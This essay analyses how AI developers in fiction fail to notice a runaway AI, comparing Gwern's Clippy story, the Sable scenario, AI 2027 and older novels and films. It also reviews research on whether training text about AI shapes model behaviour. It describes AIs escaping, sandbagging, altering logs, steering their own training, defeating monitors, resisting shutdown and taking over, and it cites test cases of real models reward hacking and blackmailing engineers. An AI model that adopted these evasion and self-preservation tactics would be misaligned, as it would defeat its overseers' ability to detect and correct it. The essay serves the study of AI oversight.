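HQU has access to live websites because MoogleBook wants agents that can handle anything on the web, and nothing very bad has happened so far. It finds a badly built site, breaks in and copies itself to the computer behind it. MoogleBook's alarms for stolen data don't go off because 50 terabytes is too little for the company to notice. There is also no auditor to notice that the exercise runs oddly long and ends with a score of zero, when HQU's scores are otherwise nearly perfect.

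Anyone could have understood that zero without knowing how HQU worked. But if MoogleBook averaged it with 10,000 near-perfect scores, the mean would fall by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. An automatic alert for any zero would have caught it, too late to prevent the escape but early enough to be useful, since the copy at first runs very slowly on a single machine.

Clippy, as the narrator now calls the escaped copy, then makes what he describes as its biggest mistake. It assumes that its developers at MoogleBook kept careful logs and may already be hunting for it, when in fact their monitoring has caught nothing. If it knew that nobody had noticed, it would do better to lie low for years or even decades. But a single copy would be easy to destroy, so it decides to move fast, and what could have been a slow takeoff becomes a fast one.

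### The week after the escape

On Friday, Clippy steals a fortune by exploiting a flaw in a new cryptocurrency. Traders discover the flaw quickly, but by Saturday Clippy has moved the money and is renting computers under false identities, using a fake face for video calls. On Sunday its computing power passes the Taipei limit, which relies on developers to report themselves. Clippy then takes over about a billion internet-connected devices.

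Several groups notice part of what is happening. Security researchers begin to study the program spreading across the internet, and Clippy attacks them on social media with convincing forgeries. On Monday a national laboratory detects strange patterns in the markets and online and switches on LevAIthan, a system about a hundred times the size of HQU. Its builders have divided it into many weak parts that can communicate only in forms people can read.

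LevAIthan is the most carefully monitored AI in the story, and it works out the danger, but all the checking makes it slow. Late that day, it tells the managers in its summary to "push the big red button now, you monkeys". They lack the authority to push it but can check for a false alarm, so they restart the whole analysis, and Clippy destroys the machine before they finish.

On Tuesday it finds a new headquarters in a billionaire's secret supercomputer, which has 500 terabytes of memory, just below the Taipei reporting requirements. The treaty didn't cover the researcher's run either, because that run used too little computing power.

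On Wednesday someone takes apart the program on an infected machine, and a few people realise that an AI is loose with far more computing power than FluttershAI had. Network operators shut down large parts of the internet on Thursday, but this mostly cuts off companies that obey the rules. Meanwhile, Clippy has trained a successor that at least matches the best humans at almost everything and surpasses them at most of it. By then it has used about nine times as much computing power as all the largest AI runs in history combined.

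By "1 Month" Clippy has wiped out humanity and is launching missiles towards the stars, in case anyone there threatens it. The last three headings have no text under them. Gwern never shows anyone at MoogleBook connecting the disaster to HQU. The researcher spends the week celebrating an accepted paper, losing money on the cryptocurrency that Clippy robbed, and arguing with strangers online.

### Objections from readers

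On LessWrong, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* drew 121 comments. Many readers admired its use of real research, but others thought the links were there mainly to impress. One called them a Gish gallop, the debating trick of burying an opponent under more arguments than they can answer. A defender replied that a Gish gallop consists of independent arguments, while Gwern's links support the steps of a single argument.

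This defence works only if the links support the steps. One reader objected that Gwern had credited the game-playing program MuZero with learning to search ahead internally, although its designers had built the search in. The commenter nostalgebraist thought MuZero might have learned some search in addition to what was built in. But nostalgebraist had read many of the cited papers and still couldn't work out how HQU's parts fitted together.

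Gwern explained that readers were meant to see the story first without its links and dismiss it as invented jargon, then reread it with the links and discover how much of it was real. Gwern designed a reading mode that hides the links until the reader reaches the end, but admitted that few people might bother to read the story twice.

An anonymous cryptography researcher objected that no real currency would use the kind of arithmetic that contains the flaw, because a calculation that normally takes a second might take minutes or hours. The researcher also thought it absurd that HQU could spread itself over rented computers and come within a factor of 100,000 of its original performance. Gwern replied that cryptocurrency developers constantly make mistakes just as bizarre, and that volunteers training small models over the internet had measured only about a fivefold slowdown. The researcher's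 broader complaint, that someone who finds errors in the parts of a story he understands has less reason to trust the rest, is harder to answer.

Other readers doubted the ending. One pointed out that new machines require factories, and that Clippy risked making people panic and shut everything down by acting so openly. Gwern answered that shutting down the internet is difficult even for a country at war, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

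Most of these objections concern what happens after the escape. MoogleBook's mistakes are ordinary, and a company could make them with a much less exotic program. The sudden change at 3 a.m. matters more to the argument about detection. Nostalgebraist asked why it had to be grokking and not some other jump. If HQU had improved gradually over many runs, the researcher would have had more chances to notice, starting with the odd results that worried his reviewer.

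### Can stories about bad AIs make real ones worse?

One reader thought it very implausible that an AI would turn into Clippy by reading about Clippy, but still asked Gwern to hide the page from programs that collect text from the web. Another suggested filling the internet with plausible stories about friendly AIs, so that a system would recognise itself in those instead. A third replied that HQU copies Clippy because Clippy's plan earns it more reward, and that a story about a friendly AI wouldn't offer that gain.

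Researchers have since tested whether text about AI changes how models behave. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025), preliminary work from the AI company Anthropic, studied reward hacking, which means earning a high score in ways that violate the intent of a task. The researchers wrote one set of documents describing Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking and another describing it as never doing so. Neither set showed how to do it.

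Further training on the unfavourable documents raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent in one model and from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent in another. The favourable documents lowered it to 3.5 and 2.9 per cent. When Hu and colleagues added more realistic training afterwards, the worst effects largely disappeared, though some weaker ones remained.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a language model from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. The versions differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed, including passages about fictional villains such as HAL. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents,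 which showed AIs behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

Each model then answered 4,174 questions by choosing between two actions, one of which was misaligned (contrary to what the model's developers intended). The questions covered topics such as deception, sandbagging and seeking power, and Tice and colleagues based some of them on the scenario *AI 2027*. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but not like those in the second.

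| What the model read about AI | Situations the documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, so the ordinary web probably does make models somewhat worse. Good examples had a very large effect, but extra bad examples had only a small one, which did not extend to new situations. Tice and colleagues then trained all four models to be helpful and safe, and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. After this, the model given good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model given extra bad examples now also did better than the ordinary one.

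These results come from small models answering simple questions. The artificial documents included news articles and research papers as well as science fiction passages and film plots, so the experiment cannot separate the influence of a story like Gwern's from that of a technical paper warning about the same danger.

Anthropic has made a more specific claim about fiction. In tests before its 2025 release, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when told that it could be replaced. Euronews (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil".

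The underlying research is more cautious. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think the main problem was that Claude's safety training consisted mostly of conversations and hardly covered tasks in which the model acts on its own. They argue that Claude, in an unfamiliar situation, treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. They say it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction. As evidence, they report that a Claude model misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a different name.

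Kutasov and colleagues also tried a version of the LessWrong reader's remedy. They trained a model on stories about AIs that behave admirably, together with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. This doesn't prove that bad stories caused the problem, because training a model to advise users on their own ethical dilemmas also cut misconduct on three tests, from 22 to about 1 per cent.

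A model can also pick up behaviour from stories whose characters aren't AIs. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people. In 100 of them, a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. Without those 100 stories, the rate after an insult was below 1 per cent.

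Models in these experiments picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled them. When helpful characters often talked about bees and dismissive ones often talked about crows, the model was more likely to talk about bees. If the same holds for fictional machines, an arrogant tyrant like Colossus may influence a model less than a friendly assistant that turns on its user.

Whether such effects last through the rest of a modern model's training is less certain. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived further training by trial and error. But *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and cites a study in which similar effects tended to disappear once researchers trained the models to reason. HQU also changes far more abruptly than the models in these experiments. It adopts a new identity after a few encounters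 with text about paperclips, whereas Hu and colleagues used tens of millions of words and the smallest effective set in *Story Imprinting* contained 100 stories.

Developers could keep such stories out of training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests filtering out "AI doom" text, but warns that models might then be less useful for research on keeping AI safe. Judging by Tice and colleagues' figures, developers would gain more by adding accounts of AIs that behave well than by removing Gwern's story.

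## Sable and AI 2027: stories set inside a modern AI company

MoogleBook loses control of HQU while the only person responsible for it is asleep. Two stories from 2025 give their fictional companies much better defences. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025 to argue against building superintelligence. Its middle part describes how an AI named Sable escapes from a company called Galvanic. *AI 2027*, published online that April by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a company called OpenBrain month by month. Both companies supervise their systems with other AIs and set up honeypots, which are staged temptations that show whether a system will misbehave.

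### A night of mathematics

Sable combines three new features. It has a long-term memory, it performs better the more machines it runs on at once, and it reasons mostly in lists of numbers instead of words. Nobody has trained an AI this way before, so nobody knows what it will be able to do.

According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Galvanic tests Sable by running it on 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours. The test is a set of hard math problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

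The organisation AI in Context retold the story in a 40-minute video, and AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's estimate of how much thinking this involves. Sable thinks in vectors, which are lists of numbers, at a rate of a hundred per second on each GPU:

100 vectors × 200,000 GPUs × 57,600 seconds ≈ 1.15 trillion vectors

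Even if each vector were equivalent to only one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need about fourteen thousand years to think a trillion of them. Galvanic could keep a complete record of the night, but its staff could read only a tiny sample of it.

SuperSummary adds that Sable assigns roughly 13,000 of its parallel lines of thought to the mathematics and uses the rest to gain knowledge and improve its own thinking. If each GPU runs one line of thought, the mathematics takes up about 6.5 per cent of the machine. An auditor like Gene in *Avogadro Corp* would find nothing wrong, because Galvanic itself assigned all 200,000 GPUs to the test.

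### Reasoning that nobody can read

A company might accept unreadable reasoning because it works better. *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain makes this choice, explains why. A model that reasons in words has to put each step into a token, which is a word or part of a word. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, each one carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, bits of information. Each of Sable's vectors contains 16,384 numbers. At 16 bits per number, a vector could carry about 262,000 bits, nearly 16,000 times as much as a token. A model may not use all of that capacity, but this upper limit shows how much it might gain by reasoning in vectors instead of words.

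Galvanic has trained Sable not to escape, using half a dozen tricks that all worked on earlier models. About an hour into the run, Sable has thought so much about how to think that it is using new concepts, and an alarm that should go off does not. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to an alarm trained to detect thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts. It might work in both English and Spanish, but it would miss someone who thought about electricity and air pressure instead.

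The alarm would still have gone off on an old example of dangerous reasoning, so testing it on one would not have shown Galvanic the fault. The staff needed an example in Sable's new concepts, but they didn't know Sable had any. Yudkowsky and Soares give a real precedent. Companies trained early chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese.

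In its video, AI in Context made Sable more like present systems, to suggest that a more powerful version of existing technology might be dangerous enough. This Sable reasons in tokens and runs as many separate copies. But people can read tokens, so the video's story presumably depends more on nobody reading Sable's reasoning.

### Why Sable leaves the Riemann hypothesis unsolved

Sable has no direct access to the internet, so it plans to use its own training to escape. The next day, Galvanic will use gradient descent to adjust Sable's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, making the thinking behind its successful answers more likely in future. While solving a problem, Sable therefore repeats the thoughts it wants later copies to have, so that training reinforces them along with the thoughts that solved the problem.

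In the morning Galvanic's engineers are pleased with the results and carry out the training. It gives Sable's copies a tendency to cooperate with one another and conceal their abilities, but the engineers know only that they have rewarded correct answers. Merrinoe's staff in *The Invisible Boy* at least knew which changes they were making to their computer.

Sable solves several modest theorems but deliberately leaves the Riemann hypothesis alone, because a proof would attract too much attention. This is sandbagging, and the engineers have no reason to suspect it, since no mathematician has proved the hypothesis either. They would learn more from problems of graded difficulty with known answers, though Sable could fail some of those on purpose too.

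In reality, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026, with the help of AI. A real Sable would have to fail deliberately at a different problem, and it might have less reason to do so, since one more famous proof would attract less attention.

### Stolen weights and altered logs

A few days later, Galvanic releases Sable to large companies. The copies on their networks start to cooperate and steal Sable's weights from Galvanic. The weights take up eight terabytes, much less than the 50 terabytes that failed to set off MoogleBook's alarms. Sable then acquires 2,000 GPUs, a hundredth of the number it used on the first night, and runs on them unobserved.

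Sable wants to make itself more intelligent, but it faces the same difficulty as its makers. Gradient descent might change its goals, and Sable doesn't understand its own workings well enough to redesign itself by hand. It settles for replacing the weights of Sable-mini, a cheaper model that Galvanic is about to release publicly, with weights it designed. It alters Galvanic's logs to hide the change. P-1 and ELOPe also falsify the records people would use to check on them.

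Logs also mislead the investigators of a later disaster. A virus escapes from an institute in San Francisco, and a researcher there says his AI suggested the project, but the logs show the AI repeatedly warning him against it. Sable designed the virus, which gives its victims several kinds of cancer. People then use every GPU in the world to run Sable-mini in search of cures. SuperSummary's detailed account doesn't mention anyone working out what Sable is doing.

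Sable does not completely understand its own thinking until three years after it leaves Galvanic. It then rewrites itself repeatedly and quickly becomes a superintelligence. Galvanic's mistake on the first night therefore comes long before the fastest part of the takeoff. By the time that part begins, humans have lost most of their power to intervene.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares mean as prediction

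Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the story from their forecast in a coda. According to SuperSummary, they offer Sable's design, Galvanic's precautions and Sable's strategy as illustrations and say the timing is uncertain. They predict only the ending, in which humanity loses to a superintelligence if companies keep racing to build one. They compare this to playing chess against the program Stockfish, where a person can't foresee the program's moves but can easily predict the result. An index to the book's online supplement, *Part II*, describes the ending as their "actual best guess" about what is physically possible.

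*Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that the story uses an especially slow and comprehensible version of the plausible expansions, partly for the reader's benefit. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped straight to superintelligence, but that would have felt less plausible.

In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, the supplement also explains that if the company had taken no precautions, readers might have attributed Sable's success to Yudkowsky and Soares's cynicism about AI companies. They expect the most reckless real companies to be much less careful than Galvanic, and argue that these are the ones that matter because three careful companies cannot stop a fourth from going ahead.

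*Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* defends the company's blunders as realistic. It calls Galvanic's carelessness "one of the weakest points in the story", apparently meaning the point where people could most easily have prevented the disaster. A sufficiently paranoid company would have seen the warning signs and shut Sable down, rather than trying cleverer ideas until the signs disappeared. The chess comparison is therefore less useful for the first night, when Galvanic could still have avoided the contest by shutting Sable down.

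Some readers object that too much changes in one night. The methods that controlled every earlier model all fail at once, which makes the lessons of those models look worthless. In the book's defence, earlier AIs in the story had also thought about avoiding retraining, and real companies introduce several improvements in a single model. But Yudkowsky and Soares describe safety methods as shallow tricks and the AI's abilities as deep, which assumes much of what they need to show. Safety methods could also improve from one model to the next.

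### OpenBrain knows how fast its system is

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a fairly good idea of what its systems can do. By March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up 30 times. By September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. With 300,000 copies of Agent-4, OpenBrain makes roughly a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, about 50 times as fast as it would without AI.

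People outside OpenBrain are months behind. In July, rival companies release systems that approach what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain then sells the public Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of Agent-3. The President knows more than most, and in August he worries that the AIs may be flattering him as politicians do. OpenBrain assures him that its systems are fully obedient and that it has tested them extensively.

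Those tests are hard to interpret. During honesty training, OpenBrain's safety team catches Agent-3 in fewer and fewer lies, and the narrator remarks that it has either become more honest or "gotten better at lying". Suppose Agent-3 lies in 10 per cent of its reports and the team catches half of those lies, so the team finds lies in 5 per cent of reports. If that figure later falls to 1 per cent, Agent-3 may be lying in only 2 per cent of its reports, with the team still catching half of the lies, or it may still be lying in 10 per cent, with the team catching one lie in ten.

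Agent-4 plots against its developers, whereas Agent-3 only flattered them. Agent-4's training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and could teach it honesty only where somebody could check the answers. As a result, the copies of Agent-4 collectively want to keep doing research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. They mostly do what OpenBrain asks, but they deliberately underperform on the small part of the safety research that might expose them, and they plan to make the next system, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4.

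### How Agent-4 comes under suspicion

The first clue comes from adding noise, small random disturbances, to copies of Agent-4. The copies get better at some safety tasks, even though noise ought to make a system worse at its work. It is as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do those tasks badly. Galvanic might have learned something about Sable's mathematics by running the same test.

The second clue comes from probes, detectors that OpenBrain has trained on many examples of bad behaviour to recognise the corresponding activity inside a model. They indicate that Agent-4 is often thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Unlike Galvanic's alarm, the probes do go off, but an unknown number of their alarms are false.

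The safety team has also deliberately built models with bad aims to test whether its methods would correct them, and the methods failed. This doesn't prove that Agent-4 has bad aims, but it means that Agent-4's good behaviour in training is poor evidence that it doesn't.

Together the clues are worrying but leave room for honest disagreement. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Agent-4 is plotting, and that a given warning sign would appear 90 per cent of the time if it were plotting and 50 per cent if it weren't. One sign raises the estimate to about 17 per cent, and three independent signs raise it to about 39 per cent. The real increase should be smaller because Agent-3 does much of the testing, so the signs in the story are not fully independent. Even if a researcher and an executive agreed on all these numbers, they could still disagree about whether to stop.

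The researchers circulate a memo and ask OpenBrain to suspend Agent-4 and bring back Agent-3. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is only two months behind. OpenBrain also relies on Agent-4 for its daily work and computer security.

In October someone leaks the memo to the New York Times, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time. The backlash is enormous. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers finally make their case to people outside the company. The chief executive proposes to continue at almost full speed, with more safety training and better monitoring.

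### Two endings that turn on two votes

The committee votes 6–4, and the reader chooses which way. A change of mind by two of its ten members separates the two endings.

In *AI 2027*'s "race" ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 in use. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Weaker AIs flag some of Agent-4's research as suspicious, but when people ask for an explanation, Agent-4 pretends the work is too complicated for them. The safety team writes more urgent memos, which the company ignores.

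Agent-4 learns to understand its own workings, as Sable does, and uses this knowledge to build Agent-5. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November. Agents 2, 3 and 4 are supposed to watch it, but Agents 2 and 3 are obsolete and Agent-4 is on its side. Agent-5 has also designed much of the monitoring system. It knows what evidence would make the committee stop it and makes sure none appears. By the end of December, people have probably lost their last chance to keep control. In 2030 a later system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

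In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, which starts from the same point, the committee locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share. The copies then have to message one another in English, which weaker AIs can read quickly enough to find lies. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside experts, making the safety team five times as strong.

The team then isolates saved versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and asks each the same questions about its research, like detectives questioning suspects in separate rooms. Every version gives the excuse that the work is too complicated, which each can think of without consulting the others. But the experts keep asking for details, and the versions contradict each other. The same excuse works in the race ending, where nobody presses hard enough.

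The investigators discover that Agent-4 has largely figured out how networks like itself work and has hidden this from them. This persuades OpenBrain to shut it down. The replacement, Safer-1, has to think in English. It speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, so OpenBrain gives up more than two-thirds of the speedup to be able to read its system's thoughts. Safer-1 still has bad aims, but it can't plot much without someone noticing.

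Later, another AI, China's DeepCent-2, successfully hides its aims. American diplomats tell China that the system is probably only pretending to be loyal, and offer tests that the Chinese can run themselves. The tests show nothing wrong. The Americans then ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at the data centres where the tests ran. The High Lab's researchers likewise could check their system only on machines that it controlled. DeepCent-2 is disloyal, and privately tells the Americans' AI so.

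The slowdown ending is happier for most people, but its method of detection also becomes less reliable over time. By April 2028 the best American system is vastly more intelligent than any human, and AIs have written most of the tests and arguments for its safety. The human researchers cannot keep up, and some beg for more time.

### From hidden abilities to hidden aims

In most of the earlier stories, the developers are mainly wrong about what their system can do. Merrinoe thinks his computer cannot act independently, Gregory thinks P-1 is dead, and HQU's developer thinks he has started a routine run. OpenBrain's staff know that Agent-4 is a better researcher than they are, but they are wrong about its goals. Nathan in *Ex Machina* is most like them, because he expects Ava to deceive people and wants to measure how well she does it.

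Developers have more trouble judging a system's aims than its abilities. A system that writes a working program has shown that it can, whatever its motives, but good behaviour is much weaker evidence of its aims, as Bostrom's treacherous turn illustrates. OpenBrain's researchers face this problem with Agent-3, whose conduct fits both loyalty and patient plotting, and most of them choose the reassuring explanation.

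An AI with hidden aims can also hide some of its abilities. Agent-4 shows OpenBrain its skill at research because that skill earns it trust and computing power. It conceals its progress in understanding AI systems because people could use that progress to discover its aims. OpenBrain could therefore measure Agent-4's overall speed accurately and still learn nothing about the ability that matters most for catching it.

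The story of Sable belongs mainly with the older ones. Galvanic runs Sable without knowing what it can do, misses a large improvement overnight, and the next morning sees only the modest results Sable chooses to show. But Galvanic does worry about Sable's aims, so it has an alarm for thoughts of escape. The alarm fails, and the company ends up wrong about both Sable's abilities and its aims.

*AI 2027* also says its story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the AIs that automate research still think in mostly honest English, because people would find bad goals much easier to notice. It reports that, as of April 2025, no leading company was known to have stopped using words for reasoning in its best models, and it predicts that this will change by April 2027. It warns that reasoning in English could still mislead people if companies train models to make it look good.

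### Later dates and disputed steps

The best-known revisions to *AI 2027* concern its dates. Its takeoff starts in March 2027 with a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any programming task a leading company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Superintelligence follows nine months later. The forecasters considered 2027 one of the most likely years for the coder, though one of them, Eli Lifland, already had a median estimate of 2030. In July 2025 they added a note that an updated forecast put the median a year and a half later. In December they corrected a graph whose original curve should have come from their model but had not.

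Their estimates have since moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This is a slightly different milestone, reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The organisation's next update, published after a delay, moved the dates slightly earlier still.

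A later starting date would not change the account of how Agent-4 is detected, but a slower takeoff might change the outcome. OpenBrain's researchers become suspicious in September, and in the race ending Agent-5 is at work by November. If the step from Agent-4 to Agent-5 took two years instead of two months, the researchers would have much more time to find proof, where they had only circumstantial evidence.

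*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for RAND, finds that forecasts of advanced AI generally lack independent checks. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to challenge the assumptions of influential takeoff models, as outsiders do with climate models. But they argue that planners can use a scenario without agreeing on its probability, as military planners do when they prepare for a war that may never happen. On that view, *AI 2027* could help a company prepare for an AI like Agent-4 even if the scenario's dates are wrong.

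The slowdown ending also has a problem, because an AI as capable as Agent-4 might foresee that the committee will lock its shared memory, and prevent it. One possible explanation is that Agent-4 may be brilliant at AI research but much weaker at office politics. The committee could also decide in private and act before Agent-4 finds out, but this is harder to believe because Agent-4 runs the company's computer security. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a later scenario posted on LessWrong, finds it plausible that Agent-4 would not "go down without a fight" and explores what might happen if it resisted.

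Kokotajlo and colleagues anticipated some of this. They compare guessing such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and say they wrote a concrete story anyway because it taught them more than an abstract claim would. They also avoid assuming that a superintelligence can talk anyone into anything. Agent-5 gets its way by being very good at ordinary lobbying and office politics. In response to the suspicion that such a story might help bring about what it predicts, they say in a note to *AI 2027* that they hope it "does not come to pass".

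AI 2027 recommends neither of its endings. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-authors proposed an international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo said AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outside groups could check their work. At OpenBrain, such a rule would have let outsiders see the noise tests and probe results in September, before anyone leaked the memo.

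## What the stories share and where they differ

In all eleven works, somebody misjudges an AI, but the mistake lasts a few hours in one and 29 years in another, and people make it for different reasons.

| Work | What the developers believed | How the growth stayed hidden | A sign they could have seen | Who noticed | Who heard about it | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Invisible Boy* (1957) | The computer cannot act independently | Staff made the changes it recommended | Punch cards recording seven overridden restraints | Merrinoe | His colleagues, who then reassured the president | 29 years |
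| *Colossus* (novel 1966, film 1970) | It will only do its defence job | It hardly did; staff took the signs for good news | Unrequested messages, then unknown mathematics | Forbin and his staff | The President | Hours |
| *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) | Gregory thinks his program is dead | It took spare capacity and falsified usage reports | Storage missing from thousands of computers | Burke, and Gregory once P-1 contacted him | The government | Two to three years |
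| *Neuromancer* (1984) | Its limits will hold | People it had hired acted for it | A backstreet surgeon's valuable patents | Turing agents and the company's own computers | Ashpool, who was about to kill himself | About 20 years of preparation, then hours |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) | The archive is only a library | The network faked what researchers saw and heard | Six months without a supply ship | Sjana and Arne | Other researchers; outsiders too late | About a year, then days |
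| *Avogadro Corp* (2011) | It is an email assistant that needs too many servers | It rewrote email about itself | Money and servers all going to one project | Gene and Mike | David | Apparently weeks |
| *Her* (2013) | Unknown | Nobody at Elements seems to check | Thousands of simultaneous conversations | Samantha herself | Theodore | Apparently months |
| *Ex Machina* (2014) | Ava may manipulate people but cannot get out | Caleb lied and changed the door program | Daily power cuts | Nathan, in part | Nobody outside the house | A week |
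| Gwern's Clippy story (2022) | It is a routine run that will probably fail | Averages concealed the jump | One zero among near-perfect scores | Security researchers and a rival AI | The rival AI's managers | Under a day to escape, a month to extinction |
| The story of Sable (2025) | Its safety training has worked | Nobody could read its reasoning, and it held back results | Most of its reasoning was not about the mathematics | Nobody | Nobody | 16 hours, then over three years |
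| *AI 2027* (2025) | Agent-4 is a brilliant researcher that mostly obeys | It underperformed on some safety research | Better results after researchers added noise | The safety team | Company leaders, then the press and government | About nine months |

These works are hand-picked, so the table doesn't show how common each way of missing a takeoff is, in fiction or anywhere else. A fair sample of the genre would include many stories with no hidden growth to detect. In the *Terminator* films, for example, the defence computer Skynet tries to exterminate humanity as soon as it comes to life.

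*Colossus* and *Her* are the only stories in which the clearest sign of the AI's growth directly shows how capable it is. In most of the other stories, the clearest sign is a side effect, such as a missing ship or a run of purchases, which someone watching only test scores would have missed.

### Five ways to miss a takeoff

The plots rely on five devices, and most of the works combine several.

In some of the stories, nobody is checking on the AI. Nobody reads Merrinoe's punch cards, the owners of Wintermute leave their company to run itself, and no employee of Elements appears. Ordinary diligence might have been enough in these cases. If the seven overrides in *The Invisible Boy* were evenly spaced, they came about four years apart, and anyone who had read the cards after the third would have had well over a decade to act.

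Careful monitoring helps much less when the measure being used does not register the change. Gwern's story and the account of Sable's first night both rely mainly on this. HQU's jump is hidden in an average, and Galvanic's alarm detects only the kinds of thought found in earlier models. Merrinoe's staff have a similar problem, because their computer's answers are accurate. Having more people watch the same charts would not have helped, because they would have been reassured too.

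In other plots the system falsifies what people measure. P-1 alters usage reports, ELOPe alters email, and the network in *A Fire Upon the Deep* alters nearly everything. An independent record can expose such forgery, as Gene's printouts do. But it would not expose Agent-4, or Sable when it leaves the Riemann hypothesis unsolved, because these systems perform badly on purpose and the records of their performance are accurate. OpenBrain's noise test is better suited to detecting this kind of underperformance.

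In *The Adolescence of P-1*, *Avogadro Corp*, *Neuromancer* and *Ex Machina*, a person helps hide the AI's growth. These helpers mostly have small, personal motives. Gregory wants computer time, David wants to keep his project and Caleb is infatuated. None of the three would describe himself as hiding a superintelligence, so a company that asked its staff whether they were hiding one would get honest denials.

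Finally, people see the signs and explain them away. Forbin does this with the new physics, Theodore with Samantha's growth, and OpenBrain's leaders with the safety team's memo. None of them seems to have decided beforehand which result would make them stop. Without such a decision, people debate each new sign separately, and anyone who wants to continue needs only a plausible explanation for the latest one. A rule written in advance might have led Forbin to refuse to connect Colossus to Guardian, although Colossus already had missiles it could use to force him.

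### What the plots take for granted

Beneath these devices lie five assumptions about how an intelligence explosion would go. No single work makes all of them.

| Assumption | A clear case | Works that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth needs little visible hardware or money | *The Adolescence of P-1* | *Avogadro Corp*, *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the story of Sable, *AI 2027* |
| Growth outruns the cycle of review | Gwern's Clippy story | *The Invisible Boy*, *The Adolescence of P-1*, *Neuromancer* |
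| The system hides from early on | *A Fire Upon the Deep* | *Colossus*, *Her* |
| One person notices, and others ignore or silence them | *The Invisible Boy* | *Colossus*, *Avogadro Corp*, *Her*, the story of Sable |
| No outsider has both the right to look and the power to act | *Ex Machina* | *The Adolescence of P-1*, *Neuromancer*, *AI 2027* |

A takeoff can use an enormous amount of equipment without looking odd if the owner expected to use that much. Sable and OpenBrain's systems use huge numbers of machines, but the companies assigned these themselves. ELOPe is caught out because what the project received didn't match what the company had planned for it.

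How fast the AI grows matters less than the more exciting plots suggest. The Stoneman Institute had 29 years to review its computer, and Wintermute's owners had about 20. Even in the fast stories, people often make the decisive mistake while they still have plenty of time. The builders of Colossus leave out the off switch before they turn it on, and MoogleBook presumably chose what its charts would show long before three in the morning.

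Only Merrinoe closely fits the familiar figure of the lone witness whom nobody believes. Burke persuades the government that P-1 exists, and P-1 later kills him. Forbin has a President who listens to him, but it doesn't help. Sjana and Arne convince other researchers at the High Lab. Gregory, Case and Caleb all learn a great deal but have their own reasons to say nothing, which is a more believable obstacle than having nobody listen. *AI 2027* comes closest to the familiar pattern in its race ending, where the company ignores a whole team.

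Even outsiders with all the authority they need usually fail in these stories, as the Turing agents and the soldiers who storm P-1's building do. Outsiders help to catch the system in time only in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where they have weeks of access, expert knowledge and a committee prepared to act on what they find.

### The missing false alarm

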